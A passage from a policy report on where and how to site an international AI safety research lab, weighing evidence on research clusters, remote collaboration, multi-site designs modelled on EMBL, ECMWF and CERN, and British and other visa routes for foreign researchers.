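Junior staff are also easier to find than senior staff. After 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, MATS Research concluded that AI safety organisations are short of senior people who can supervise newcomers. If senior researchers refuse to move to a cheap city, a lab there could afford plenty of junior staff but would have nobody to train them.

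## Deciding between one campus, several sites and remote work

A lab that insists on one campus will lose some good people who won't move there. Whether the campus is worth that loss depends on whether researchers do better work in a city with many others in their field, and whether a team does better work when its members share a building. These two questions are easy to confuse, but their answers could differ. A lab might put everyone under one roof in a city with few other AI researchers, or it might hire only in San Francisco and let everyone work from home.

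### What a bigger cluster is worth

The best-known evidence on cities comes from patents. *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2019) followed about 110,000 American inventors, the top tenth by number of patents, between 1971 and 2007. A cluster in this study means everyone who patents in the same city, year and broad field, such as computer science.

The best inventors may prefer San Francisco, so simply comparing cities would be misleading. Moretti instead compared each inventor's output across years, as they moved or as the cluster around them grew or shrank. The model also controls for the inventor's employer, national trends in each field, and anything that affects a whole city in a given year, such as a new airport. With these controls, a 10% larger cluster still went with about 0.66% more patents per inventor (an elasticity of 0.0662).

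An inventor's output is then proportional to cluster size raised to the power 0.0662. Output is 11% higher in a cluster five times larger (5^0.0662 = 1.11). Doubling the cluster adds a little under 5%.

Two other explanations remained. Employers in big clusters might hire people who were about to become more productive anyway, so Moretti tracked inventors' output in the years before and after a move. A local subsidy might also both attract inventors and help them invent, so he predicted each cluster's growth from what its firms were doing in other cities, which a local subsidy should not affect. Both tests seemed to show that cluster size was the cause.

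Neither test holds up. In a comment in the American Economic Review, which published the final version of Moretti's paper, Wiebe (2026) found that the first test didn't use the change in cluster size caused by a move. The corrected version shows no effect. In the second test, a coding error made the program subtract one city's figures from another's instead of comparing each city with itself a year earlier. With that fixed, the result is no longer statistically significant. Wiebe accepts that the corrected test of movers could miss a real effect, because the data misclassify some moves. Clusters may still make people more productive, but Moretti's paper doesn't establish it.

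The correlation itself still holds. Wiebe estimates an elasticity of 0.0588 after repairing the dataset, which had come out slightly differently every time the code ran. That implies a 10% gain in a cluster five times larger. But citations per patent fall as clusters grow, by about 12% in the same example. Wiebe divides each patent's citations among its inventors, so the larger teams in big clusters may account for part of the fall. Another possible explanation is that firms in big clusters file more weak patents to use in lawsuits.

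Wiebe's blog post, *Moretti replication published in AER*, lists ten problems, but none concerns Moretti's other piece of evidence, the collapse of Kodak. In 1996 Kodak employed half the inventors in Rochester, New York. Digital photography then destroyed its main business, and by 2007 the city's cluster had shrunk by about half. Rochester inventors who worked for other companies, outside photography, became about 20% less productive than inventors elsewhere. This is weaker support than it appears, because the elasticity predicts a fall of only about 4% when a cluster halves. Losing the biggest employer probably hurt Rochester's inventors in other ways too.

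A newer study, *Marshall meets Bartik* (Murata and Nakajima, 2026), identifies cause differently, using differences in state income tax that push top inventors to move within the United States for reasons unrelated to their destination. One extra top inventor raised local patenting by 6%. Patenting still rose by 4% among people who neither worked for the newcomer's employer nor invented anything with the newcomer. However, the average area in the data gained only one such inventor every two or three years and produced 86 patents a year. One more arrival in Silicon Valley, which gained about 22 a year, would surely have a much smaller effect.

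So clusters probably help somewhat, but nobody knows how much they help AI researchers, who mostly publish papers or write code. Moretti's elasticity for computer science alone is higher, at 0.194, which would mean a 37% gain in a cluster five times larger. But that estimate doesn't control for what was happening in each city each year, and leaving out that control also raises the estimate for all fields, to 0.108.

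The lab's own staff would also form a cluster wherever it was located. The Bay Area has about 265 of the counted technical safety researchers and Zurich has 3. If the lab's 200 staff were all new to the city or the field, the totals would be 465 and 203, a ratio of 2.3. Based on Moretti's main elasticity, each researcher would then be 6% more productive in the Bay Area than in Zurich. If all local machine learning researchers matter, the ratio might be ten and the gain 16%.

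An 11% gain from being in a big cluster would be equivalent to adding 22 researchers to a lab of 200. The €15 million a year that the lab would save on pay in Montreal or Singapore would fund 30 more researchers at €500,000 each. The founders can count on most of that saving, whereas the cluster effect may not exist. Being able to hire from a big cluster is a better reason to locate in one.

### Distance and new ideas

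Research on distance within teams mostly compares papers. In *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, Lin, Frey and Wu (2022) compared teams based in a single city with teams spread over two or more, using 20 million papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents. They call a paper disruptive when later authors tend to cite it without citing the work in its reference list, which suggests that it has replaced that work. When later authors tend to cite both, they treat the paper as developing existing ideas. Scores range from −1 for the most developing papers to 1 for the most disruptive. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA scores 0.96, and the 2001 paper on the human genome scores just below zero.

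Among teams in a single city, 28% of papers had a positive score, compared with 22% among teams whose members were more than 600 kilometres apart. For patents, the shares were 67% and 55%.

Most of this gap disappears when Lin and colleagues control for field, period, team size and the individual authors, leaving shares of 20.4% and 19.5% for papers, and 58.2% and 56.5% for patents. This may overcorrect, because they also control for how closely team members are connected, and distance probably weakens those connections. For papers, the real penalty is probably between one and six percentage points. It could be smaller still if people tend to work at a distance on projects whose main idea is already settled.

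Some journals print a statement of what each author did, and Lin and colleagues collected nearly 90,000 of these statements. The same scientist helped conceive the research in 63% of cases when working with people in the same city, and in 51% when the team was remote. The share who performed experiments barely changed. Distance seems to shift collaborators' role away from conceiving research and towards technical work.

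Remote work is worst for junior people. In local teams, any two authors had about a 34% chance of conceiving the research together, however unequal their citation counts. In remote teams, the chance was 33% for authors with similar citation counts, but only 23% when one had 10,000 times as many citations as the other. The lab will need to turn perhaps 150 good machine learning researchers into safety researchers, so this result matters more to it than the disruption scores.

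Distance does no obvious harm to citations. Average citations rise with distance in Lin and colleagues' data, and the pattern is similar for AI papers. According to *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026), international collaboration raises the odds that an AI paper is among the most cited 5% of its year by 24%, which would take a typical paper's chance from 5% to about 6%. Some of this increase must be because well-known researchers have more foreign collaborators.

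Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues (2025) draw a gloomier conclusion in *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact*, based on 1.6 million preprints (papers posted online before formal publication). After the pandemic began, co-authors were further apart and papers received fewer citations in their first year. But these two trends are weak evidence that distance caused the fall in citations, because the pandemic changed a great deal about research besides where people worked.

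### Video calls and office days

Experiments avoid the problem that people choose whom they work with and where. Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav randomly paired 602 people and asked them for creative uses for a product, either in the same room or over video. Scientific American's *Brainstorming on Zoom Hampers Creativity* reports that the video pairs had significantly fewer ideas but were better at picking their best one.

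They then repeated the experiment with 1,490 people at a telecommunications company in five countries, who had to propose real products. Pairs in the same room again produced more ideas, and more creative ones, according to Scimex's *Why video calls are bad for brainstorming*, but the idea each pair finally submitted was no better. Brucks and Levav think that people on a video call keep their eyes on the screen, which narrows their thinking. In the laboratory, participants who looked around the room had more ideas.

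Brucks, quoted by CORDIS, argues that the effect probably won't weaken as people get used to the software or to their teams, because it also appeared in a realistic task at a technology company. However, the experiments cover only single conversations between two people. A lab could hold its brainstorming sessions in person a few times a year and do the rest of its work over video.

The effect of remote work on a whole organisation is harder to test, but the pandemic created something close to an experiment. In *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers*, Yang, Holtz and colleagues studied 61,182 Microsoft employees in the United States around the company's switch to remote work in spring 2020. About 18% had already worked from home before the switch. School closures and general anxiety affected them too, but their place of work did not change. Yang and colleagues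 therefore estimated the effect of remote work by subtracting the changes in this group's behaviour from the changes among people who had just left the office. The estimate assumes that the two groups reacted to the pandemic in the same way, and their behaviour had at least moved in parallel beforehand.

Yang and colleagues measured who talked to whom at Microsoft over a few months. Remote work cut the share of collaboration time that people spent with contacts in other groups by about a quarter. People also made fewer new contacts and dropped fewer old ones. Remote work reduced time in meetings and calls by 5%, so the increase in video meetings that people remember seems to have come from the pandemic rather than from remote work itself. The researchers didn't measure whether Microsoft's products got worse.

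Having remote colleagues accounted for about as much of the change as working remotely did. Someone who comes into a half-empty office therefore gets only part of the benefit. *The Effects of Remote Work on Collaboration* (Holtz, 2021) suggests that companies bring whole teams in on the same days.

The best evidence on a week split between home and office is a six-month trial at Trip.com, a Chinese travel company. Bloom, Han and Liang (2024) ran it with 1,612 graduate employees and reported the results in *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance*. Employees with odd-numbered birthdays could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while the others came in all week. During the trial, 7.2% of the office group quit, compared with 4.8% of the hybrid group. Among women, the figures were 9.2% and 4.2%. Managers rarely quit under either arrangement.

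Performance reviews over two years showed no difference between the groups, even in the scores for innovation. Neither did promotions or the number of lines of code the 653 software engineers wrote. These results are only partly reassuring. The company let everyone work from home after the trial, so the later reviews compare two groups with the same arrangement. The groups also worked alongside each other. If having colleagues at home on Wednesdays made work harder for the rest of the team, it did so for both groups, and the comparison would miss it.

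### People who already know each other

Two older studies cover organisations more like the lab. Christian Catalini's *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (2018) examines laboratories at the Jussieu science campus in Paris. Because of asbestos, the campus had to clear its buildings over many years, and the laboratories moved to whatever space was free. Laboratories that became neighbours this way were about 3.5 times as likely to do research together. Most of the increase came from pairs that would otherwise have had trouble finding each other. Former neighbours went on collaborating after the moves separated them.

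Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler, in *Collaborative Research Across Disciplinary and Organizational Boundaries* (2005), studied 62 projects funded by the US National Science Foundation. Projects that involved more universities were less well coordinated and reported fewer good results. Projects that involved more disciplines did not have these problems, so the cause seems to have been working across institutions and distances. Some of the difficulty may have been administrative, since each university has its own rules and demands on professors' time. A lab with a single employer would avoid that part of the difficulty.

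Catalini's result helps explain the Microsoft study. People who already work together can carry on at a distance for quite a long time, but they don't meet anyone new. An organisation that goes remote may therefore look fine for a year or two, while it relies on relationships its staff formed in the office. A new lab has no such relationships. It would bring together 200 people from dozens of employers, many of whom have never met, so its first years are the worst time for remote work.

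### Which findings apply to machine learning

Machine learning experiments usually run on computers in another city or country. Researchers write code, start a training run and look at the results on a screen, which they can do as well from home in Lyon as from a campus in Paris. The closest comparison for this part of the job is a trial that included Trip.com's software engineers, where working from home a couple of days a week did them no measurable harm. The trial didn't test full-time remote work.

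Deciding which experiments to run is more like the tasks that people did worse at a distance. It is also a bigger part of the job in AI safety than in most of machine learning, because researchers still disagree about what the right questions are. A researcher improving an established test can follow a plan, but one trying to find out whether a model is hiding its abilities has to invent the method first, probably after many conversations about half-formed ideas. However, machine learning researchers can try out a bad idea with little effort, often within days. In Brucks and Levav's field experiment, having more ideas to choose from did not lead to a better final choice, so a team that tests its ideas quickly may not lose much by having fewer of them.

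Time zones make distance a bigger problem. In Lin and colleagues' raw figures, the share of disruptive papers falls from 28% to 24% when a team spreads across cities in the same time zone, and to 22% when it spreads across time zones. About two thirds of the drop therefore occurs even within a single time zone. Of the six cities, London, Paris and Zurich share nearly the whole working day, while London and Montreal share about three hours. The Bay Area shares no working hours with London or Singapore unless somebody starts early or stays late.

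Some work must be done on site, regardless of how remote work affects productivity. For example, a company that lets the lab examine an unreleased model may require staff to do that work at a secure site.

We can mostly only guess how AI research agents, which write code, run experiments and analyse the results with little supervision, will change this. If they take over the execution, people will spend more of their time choosing questions and arguing about what the results mean. Remote collaborators share those tasks least, so sitting together would become more valuable. But a researcher with a dozen agents needs fewer human colleagues and has less to coordinate with them. Some people may also be able to talk through a rough idea with a model at any hour. Moretti's patent data end in 2007 and Lin and colleagues' data in 2020, before these agents existed, so their numbers may already be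 out of date for AI research. Given this uncertainty, one advantage of renting a building for five years rather than building a campus is that the founders can change their minds.

### Staffing the lab

A single campus suits junior researchers and new teams best, and it doesn't require five days a week in the office. Having everyone in on the same three days each week would keep most of the contact between teams and make people less likely to leave. At Trip.com's attrition rates, a lab of 200 would lose about 19 people a year with a hybrid week and 28 without one. Researchers who have moved abroad for a job may behave differently from travel company staff in Shanghai, where half of those who reported their commute spent more than an hour and a half a day on it. But the policy costs almost nothing, so it would be worthwhile even if the benefit were smaller.

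If the lab has several sites, how it divides teams among them matters a lot. Splitting one team between London and Montreal would expose it to nearly every problem that these studies found. Two complete teams, one in each city, would lose only contact with each other, and visits and exchanges could restore some of that. The laboratories Catalini studied stayed in touch after they separated, which suggests that it helps to start people in the same place. New staff could spend their first six months at the main site before joining a smaller one.

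A fully remote lab could hire from anywhere, but it would be the worst of the three options for training newcomers, and it would have to build contacts between teams that had never worked in the same building. These drawbacks nearly rule out remote work for an organization that needs to turn 150 people into safety researchers.

Refusing all remote work also makes hiring harder, mainly for senior roles. In the 2019 survey of AI researchers, 37% of those living in the United States named no other country that they had a fair chance of moving to. If safety specialists are similar, a lab in London or Zurich that refused remote work couldn't recruit about 100 of the 265 in the Bay Area. Some of those 100 wouldn't join remotely either, and some of the others would refuse to move once they had a real offer. But the lab needs about 50 experienced people from a field of roughly 600, so it can't easily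 rule out 100 of them.

Suppose a remote researcher is worth 20% less to the lab than the same person on campus. This is pessimistic, because it is roughly the unadjusted gap in disruptive papers. The lab should still hire that person if the best candidate willing to move is less than 80% as good. That will often be true for a senior post in a field this small, and sometimes there will be no other candidate. An empty senior post also leaves about three junior researchers without a supervisor. For a junior post, the lab will usually have several good applicants willing to move, so it has little reason to hire remotely.

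The lab could reasonably have 10 or 15 senior researchers who work remotely, as long as they don't become the only supervisors of junior staff on campus. Each could run a team jointly with someone who is there every day. Bringing 15 people in for a week every two months, at perhaps €3,000 a trip, would cost €270,000 a year, about half the budget for one employee. If several of them live in the same city, which is quite likely because many specialists live around Berkeley, the lab could rent them an office and let them hire their own junior staff.

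## Designing a lab with several sites

Even an office in Berkeley for a few senior researchers and their junior staff would be a second site. Most of the experience with running several sites comes from European science, where two treaty organisations and a computing network have each divided their work differently.

### How European science divides its work

The European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) divides its research by theme among six sites in five countries. According to EMBL's *People, Processes, and Places* (2023), the Barcelona site models tissue, Rome works on epigenetics and neurobiology, Hamburg and Grenoble study the structure of molecules, and Hinxton, near Cambridge, runs public databases. Heidelberg, the oldest and largest site, covers the widest range of topics. EMBL's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives a total of 1,990 full-time equivalents but no breakdown by site.

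Some of these sites had to be where they are. Hamburg and Grenoble are next to synchrotrons, large machines that produce very intense X-rays and can't be moved. The AI safety lab's researchers can use their computers over a network, so they don't need to work near their equipment. The closest similar reason to choose a particular location would be to work near people who won't move, such as the staff of AI companies and government institutes.

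EMBL's six sites belong to one legal body and share one administration for finance, staffing and legal work. The heavy computing is in Heidelberg and Hinxton. Member states provided 44% of EMBL's €373.6 million income in 2025, and the rest came mostly from grants, donations and fees. Administrative and general support took 22% of spending, or about €79 million. Only part of that is the cost of having six sites, because an organisation on one campus would also need accountants and cleaners.

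Projects that span several units are harder to run. When EMBL piloted some, it found that it would have to change how it set budgets and assigned staff. It also needed fast network links to its four smaller sites, like those it already had between Heidelberg and Hinxton. EMBL responded by funding research programmes that span units, along with joint appointments and postdocs who work in two units at once. The safety lab would face this problem early, because testing a model for hidden abilities may require both someone who designs evaluations and someone who studies the model's internals.

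The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) divides its work between sites by function. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 305 staff in Reading, 222 in Bonn and 51 in Bologna. ECMWF describes Reading as its headquarters, Bologna as the site of its data centre, and Bonn as the main base for its work on EU programmes. Computing is therefore centralised, but far from most of its users. Bologna has 9% of the staff, and its computers handle 900,000 jobs a day.

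ECMWF had a single site for most of its history. It moved its computers to Bologna because it had outgrown the building in Reading, and it put its EU work in Bonn after Britain left the EU. Neither move had much to do with how forecasters work best. Member states pay for the core organisation, and the EU pays for its own programmes. The British and German governments are involved in new buildings at Reading and Bonn. ECMWF expects the Reading headquarters to be ready in 2027.

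Bonn is vulnerable because so much of its work depends on one funder, whose money comes in phases. In mid-2025 ECMWF's director-general, Florence Rabier, said the next six months would be critical for securing the next phase. If one government paid for a branch of the lab through a separate grant, one budget cut could leave that branch with staff but no work.

CERN keeps its accelerators in one place but spreads its computing across the world. The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid links about 170 centres in more than 40 countries, which store and process data from the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's largest accelerator. CERN keeps a copy of the raw data and supplies roughly a fifth of the computing power. Large national centres hold a second copy between them, and universities run many of the simulations. Staff at each centre work for their own institutes rather than for the grid. National funding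 agencies buy the hardware, while CERN coordinates the software and the yearly requests for capacity. The memorandum that governs the grid isn't legally binding, so a country short of money can deliver less than it promised.

Physicists can spread their computing so widely because each particle collision is a separate calculation. Many AI tests work the same way, since a model can answer each question on a different machine. But training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, which is very slow if they are in different countries. The lab could accept donated computing time from many members for its tests, but it would want one large cluster for any serious training.

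### Branches of AI safety bodies

The UK AI Security Institute announced a San Francisco office in May 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute and had just over 30 researchers, according to its *Fourth progress report*. It wanted to hire more people, work closely with the American safety institute and get to know the wider research community, according to its *Announcing our San Francisco office*. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported that the institute also wanted to build relationships with companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and would start by hiring a research director and a technical team.

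The institute as a whole has done well since then. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), it had about 100 employees by May 2026 and was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. But it is hard to credit the branch with any of this, because the profile describes an organisation that works in London. The institute has no legal power to demand models and relies on the companies' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026), and it could have earned that goodwill from London by being useful.

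The number of people the San Francisco office hired does not seem to be public. Two AI Security Institute job adverts with deadlines in summer and autumn 2026, *Misuse Red Team* and *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, list London as the only location. This is a small sample, and other teams may still hire in California.

Pay may be part of the explanation. The New York Times reports that staff below senior leadership earn at most £145,000, which is an even weaker offer in San Francisco than in London. The institute can also attract Americans without a branch there. The head of its red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, is a Harvard graduate who chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. The aim of working with the American institute also makes less sense now, because the US government renamed that body in 2025 and changed its priorities.

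FAR.AI, a non-profit AI safety research organisation in Berkeley, opened its first foreign office in Singapore in July 2026. The press release, *FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore* (2026), describes the office as a base for research, events and partnerships across the Asia-Pacific. FAR.AI is working with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority to test how persuasive chatbots are, and it has worked with the Cyber Security Agency and the National University of Singapore. All three relationships began before the office opened, so they don't prove that it was needed, but having staff nearby should make them easier to maintain.

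A more definite gain is that FAR.AI can now employ people directly in a second country. Its advert for a *Research Engineer* lists Berkeley, Singapore or remote work. People in the United States or Singapore become employees, and those who work in person can get visa sponsorship. Everyone else works through an intermediary employer or as a contractor. The Singapore office is only about four months old, and FAR.AI is small. Its advert for a *Head of Engineering (Research)* describes a plan to grow from 15 technical staff to 30. If a third of the larger team moved to Singapore, the office would have ten technical staff.

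Both branches had several aims, so it is difficult to tell whether they worked. The lab could do better by setting a target before it signs a lease. For a Bay Area site, the obvious target is the number of senior researchers it hires who had refused to move to the main campus.

### Deciding what goes where

In a hub-and-spoke layout, smaller sites depend on one main site. The founders have to decide what the smaller sites are for.

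Dividing researchers by theme keeps each team in one building. For example, the main site could study how models work internally and how to control them, while a Bay Area site ran tests that need frequent contact with companies or access to their premises. A Singapore site could test models in Asian languages, work for which there are obvious local partners. The themes have to be broad enough that each site still has useful work when research priorities change. If a site studies only one technique, its staff will have a strong incentive to keep studying it even if it turns out not to work.

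A division by function works when one side can use the other's work without much conversation. A forecaster in Reading doesn't need to know the engineer in Bologna who replaces a failed disk. The lab can safely put its computers, and probably its payroll, in a different city from its researchers. But it would be a mistake to have researchers in one city invent tests and researchers in another run them. Researchers who collaborate at a distance already tend to get the technical tasks, and this division would make that permanent, so the second city would find it hard to keep good people.

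Some governments will prefer to divide the lab by member state, with each country's site doing a bit of everything. This helps with fundraising and gives ministers a site to visit in their own country. CERN's grid divides its computing in roughly this way, but computing hours are more interchangeable than researchers. Ten small groups would have trouble hiring ten good directors from a field of about 600 people.

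The best arrangement is probably to divide people among the sites by theme and put the computers wherever power and security are good, except for work on unreleased models that a company keeps at a secure site.

Small sites are expensive because every site needs people for certain support jobs, whatever its size. Suppose each site needs four people to handle the building, computer security, staffing and local law. A site with 10 researchers then has two support staff for every five researchers, while a site with 30 has about one for every seven. EMBL as a whole has roughly one administrative or general support post for every five other posts. A site with 20 researchers would have the same ratio before counting any help from headquarters.

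The need for supervision raises the minimum. If a quarter of the lab's researchers are experienced specialists, a site of 10 has two or three of them. When a company hires one away, some junior staff lose their supervisor, and there may be nobody nearby who can take over. A site of 30 has seven or eight, enough to run three teams even if one resigns. Thirty is a sensible minimum for a research site, but a data centre needs only enough staff to run its machines.

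Rotating staff is the cheapest way to keep the sites connected. If two sites have 30 people each, who stay for three years on average, the lab replaces 20 of them each year. Sending each newcomer to the main site for six months would require 10 extra desks there. Established staff are harder to move because of partners' jobs and children's schools, so visits of a week or a month will suit most of them better. EMBL requires most staff to leave after nine years for a different reason, to bring in new ideas and send trained people back to member states.

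### The example lab in three layouts

The example lab has 200 technical staff, so there are 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs of colleagues. On one campus, every pair shares a building. If 140 people work in London, 30 in the Bay Area and 30 in Singapore, only 10,600 pairs share a site, with 140 × 139 / 2 = 9,730 in London and 435 at each of the smaller sites. The remote layout in the table assumes that people live around the same three cities in the same numbers but have no offices.

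| Layout | Pairs who share a building | Share of all pairs | Pairs with the same office hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One campus | 19,900 | 100% | 19,900 |
| 140 in London, 30 in the Bay Area, 30 in Singapore | 10,600 | 53% | 10,600 |
| Fully remote | 0 | 0% | 10,600 |

Moving 30% of the staff out of London therefore separates 47% of the pairs of colleagues. This figure overstates the effect on collaboration, because nobody works closely with all 199 colleagues. If the lab has 20 teams of 10, only 900 pairs are teammates. Assigning people to sites at random would separate about 420 of those pairs, while keeping each team at one site would separate none.

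The loss falls mostly on the small sites. Someone in London still has 139 colleagues in the building, while someone in Singapore has 29. Closing the Singapore site and moving its staff to London would raise the share of pairs of colleagues who work in the same building from 53% to 74%.

Time zones are a bigger problem than the headcounts suggest. If everyone works from nine to five local time, no two of the Singapore, London and Bay Area offices are open together in winter, because each closes as the next one opens. In summer, London and Singapore share one hour, but the Bay Area still shares none with either. EMBL and ECMWF offer little guidance on this problem, because the time difference between their sites is never more than an hour.

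Two sites can overlap by shifting their hours. If London works from 11am to 7pm one day a week and the Bay Area works from 8am to 4pm, they share three hours. The same shifts work between Singapore and London, and between the Bay Area and Singapore. Managers should fix the day in advance so that parents can arrange childcare. Any meeting of all three sites will fall at an unsocial hour for someone. The least bad time in winter is 7am at one site, 3pm at another and 11pm at the third. If the lab needs such meetings, the sites should take turns at the late slot, because otherwise the smallest site will always get it.

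With three sites spread around the world, a lab could have someone at work at every hour to watch a long experiment or respond quickly when a company reports a dangerous failure. But most research doesn't need night cover, and London, Zurich and Montreal would be much easier to run together. Even Zurich and Montreal, which have the largest time difference, share two hours of a nine-to-five day.

The extra cost of running several sites is a minor consideration. Four support staff at each of two extra sites would cost €1.2 million a year, at €150,000 per person. Bringing all 60 people to London for a week four times a year would add €720,000, at €3,000 per person per trip. The total is just under 2% of the lab's €100 million staff budget.

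The Bay Area site looks worth that, because hiring 10 of the roughly 100 specialists there who may refuse to leave the United States would fill a fifth of the lab's senior posts. The hiring case for Singapore is weaker, so a site there would need another justification, such as regional partnerships, lower costs or diplomacy. Making the lab fully remote, with staff in the same three cities, would remove its buildings without adding any overlapping working hours.

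### How sites multiply

EMBL has sites in Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Spain, which are also its five largest contributors and together pay two thirds of the ordinary contributions from member states. These countries may not have bargained for their sites, since big countries are also more likely to have synchrotrons and genome centres. But a finance minister whose country pays a large share every year will notice if another country gets all the jobs.

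Each government has an incentive to push for a site of its own, even if it raises the lab's total costs. Suppose ten governments share those costs equally, and a new site of 30 people costs €1 million a year more than housing the same people at the main campus. The host pays only €100,000 of that extra cost. In return, it gets a site with an annual budget of about €15 million, at €500,000 per researcher, plus some prestige. Every other government has the same incentive, and they can trade votes, each supporting the others' sites in return for its own. With ten sites of 20 people, only 1,900 pairs of colleagues would share a building, or about 10% of the total, and each government's share of the extra costs would equal the full extra cost of its own site.

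Splitting the lab among several sites is also the easiest way to settle a dispute over location, as happened with the Square Kilometre Array radio telescope. The last large funder to sign has the most leverage, so founders should agree on limits before anyone pledges money.

One way to limit the number of sites is to make each host pay the extra cost of its own. A partial precedent is the additional €10.9 million Britain paid EMBL in 2025, mainly for data infrastructure at Hinxton, which took its total contribution above Germany's. However, an extra cost of €1 million is a bargain for a €15 million site, so the rule would deter few governments, and the richest could simply buy a site.

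Numerical limits in the founding agreement would be more effective. The agreement could allow a main site and no more than two others, each with at least 30 researchers, and require a unanimous vote to change these limits. Unanimity usually slows international bodies, but that is useful here because any government without a site would have a reason to vote against a change.

Governments without a site will want something else for their money. The lab could offer them fellowships, visiting posts and partnerships with national institutes. EMBL has partner institutes in several countries where it has no site, and it received 823 visiting scientists and students in 2025, 70% of them from member states. A country that insists on a visible facility could host computers for the lab's tests, as countries do for CERN's grid.

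Finally, each small site could have a five-year lease and close when it ends unless the members vote to renew. Closing a research site is painful once families have settled there, so the vote should come at least a year before the lease ends. Sites that house only computers are easier to close. CERN, for example, rented space in a second data centre in Budapest from 2013 and left when the contract ended in 2019.

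## Comparing visa routes for foreign researchers

The lab will hire foreigners under the host country's ordinary immigration rules unless it is a treaty organisation, which can usually negotiate easier entry for its staff. When comparing countries' rules, it matters whether a recruit qualifies, whether their partner can work, and whether a family that moves in 2027 will still have the same rights in 2032. Fees and waiting times are easy to compare, but they matter less and will rarely decide where the lab should go.

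This section compares visa systems using three hypothetical recruits. All are Indian citizens, so they don't benefit from European free movement and mostly avoid the security checks aimed at rival states.

- The professor is famous and has won a major prize.
- The engineer is 26, with a bachelor's degree from a good university, four years of experience and few publications. The lab offers €90,000, or more where local rules demand it.
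- The researcher has a doctorate and a solid record, earns €150,000, and has a partner who wants to keep working.

These are the main routes as of December 2026. The fees are approximate, and the American ones assume a non-profit employer that pays for fast processing.

| Route | Sponsor | Fees per worker | Time to a decision | First permit | Can the partner work? | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
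| UK Global Talent | None | £800, plus £1,000 a year for health care | 1–3 months | Up to 5 years | Yes | Probably after 3 years |
| UK Skilled Worker | Employer | £819–£1,865, plus health care and an employer's levy | About a month | Up to 5 years | Yes | After 3, 5 or 10 years, mostly by salary |
| US O-1 | Employer or agent | $3,500 | 3 weeks, then a consular interview | Up to 3 years | No | Needs a separate green card |
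| US H-1B, outside the cap | Employer | $4,000 | 3 weeks, then a consular interview | Up to 3 years | Not at first | Needs a separate green card |
| US EB-1 | None, or employer | $5,000 | Months, or years for Indian and Chinese applicants | Permanent | Yes | Immediate |
| Swiss residence permit | Employer | A few hundred francs | 2–3 months | 1 year, renewable | Yes | After 10 years, sometimes 5 |
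| French Talent permit | Employer or research host | A few hundred euros | 1–3 months | Up to 4 years | Yes | After 5 years |
| Canadian Global Talent Stream | Employer | C$1,500 | 1–2 months, including Quebec's approval | Up to 3 years | Usually | Quebec selects, and expects French |
| Singapore Employment Pass | Employer | S$330 | 2 weeks | 2 years | Only with their own work pass | At the government's discretion |

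### Britain

The Global Talent visa is for people whom experts recognise as leaders, or likely future leaders, in research, technology or the arts. Winners of certain prizes have had a fast track since 2021, according to the update history of UK Visas and Immigration's *Global Talent* (2020). Others qualify through an academic post, a fellowship, a research grant from an approved funder, or an endorsement from a body such as the Royal Society.

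The government has been adding to this list. In April 2026 it widened the fast track for academic appointments and PhD-level jobs, and in August it let more than 100 companies, including AstraZeneca and Arm, back applicants for the first time (Alencar, 2026, *Private firms to recommend global talent visa picks for first time*). A new lab would not automatically be an approved host, so it should get onto one of these lists before it starts hiring. Otherwise each recruit would need an individual endorsement, which the professor could easily get but the engineer might not.

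The Global Talent visa seems fairly secure. The Migration Advisory Committee, which independently advises the government on immigration, published its *Talent routes review* (2026) on 17 November. The committee found that the visa largely meets its objectives and needs only small changes, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Migration Advisory Committee recommends abolishing Innovator Founder visa over poor business performance*. It estimated that each person who arrived on the visa in 2022/23 will pay about £420,000 more in taxes over a lifetime than they cost the state. The committee's main worry was low pay. Between 8% and 21% of that year's arrivals earned less than £12,571 in their second year, many of them in the creative industries. Low pay shouldn't be an issue for anyone at the lab, but the committee's concern could lead to stricter income checks.

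The visa is expensive for families because everyone pays a health charge in advance. The charge is about £1,000 a year for each adult and £800 for each child, so a couple with two children would pay about £18,000 for five years, plus £3,000 in application fees. The lab could reasonably cover these costs, which would total about £2 million if all 100 foreign recruits brought families of four.

Britain's visa refunds won't help a public laboratory much. *Britain to offer visa refunds to woo tech scale-ups* (Koopman, 2026) describes a scheme that repays firms between £819 and £1,865 per worker. The scheme is for fast-growing companies, not public laboratories, and the refunds are small compared with the health charge.

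The engineer would probably come on a Skilled Worker visa instead. The lab would sponsor it and pay a levy. The engineer's salary, about £79,000, is well above the minimum. From spring 2027 the salary floor for each occupation will drop from the median wage to the 25th percentile, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Budget unveils reforms to create Europe’s ‘most pro-business migration system’*. In the October 2026 Budget, the government also promised to open the High Potential Individual visa to graduates of the world's top 150 institutions. That visa needs no sponsor, but it lasts only two years for someone without a doctorate and doesn't lead to settlement by itself.

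Britain has caused the most anxiety over settlement, the right to stay permanently. In November 2025 the government proposed "earned settlement", which would make many migrants wait longer and would assess their partners separately. A Global Talent holder might have settled after three years while their husband or wife waited ten or more. Salmon (2026), in *How earned settlement will affect UK research*, explains which proposals the Home Office kept when it announced its decisions on 2 November 2026. A partner who arrives with the main applicant can now settle at the same time, but one who comes later has to complete the full period from their own arrival. The lab therefore has good reason to move families together.

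The waiting time for settlement will depend mostly on pay. People who earn more than £125,000 can settle after three years, and so can a "highest talent group", which will probably include Global Talent holders. The government was waiting for the committee's review before defining the group. Skilled Workers who earned at least £50,271 in three of the previous five years wait five years, and most others wait ten.

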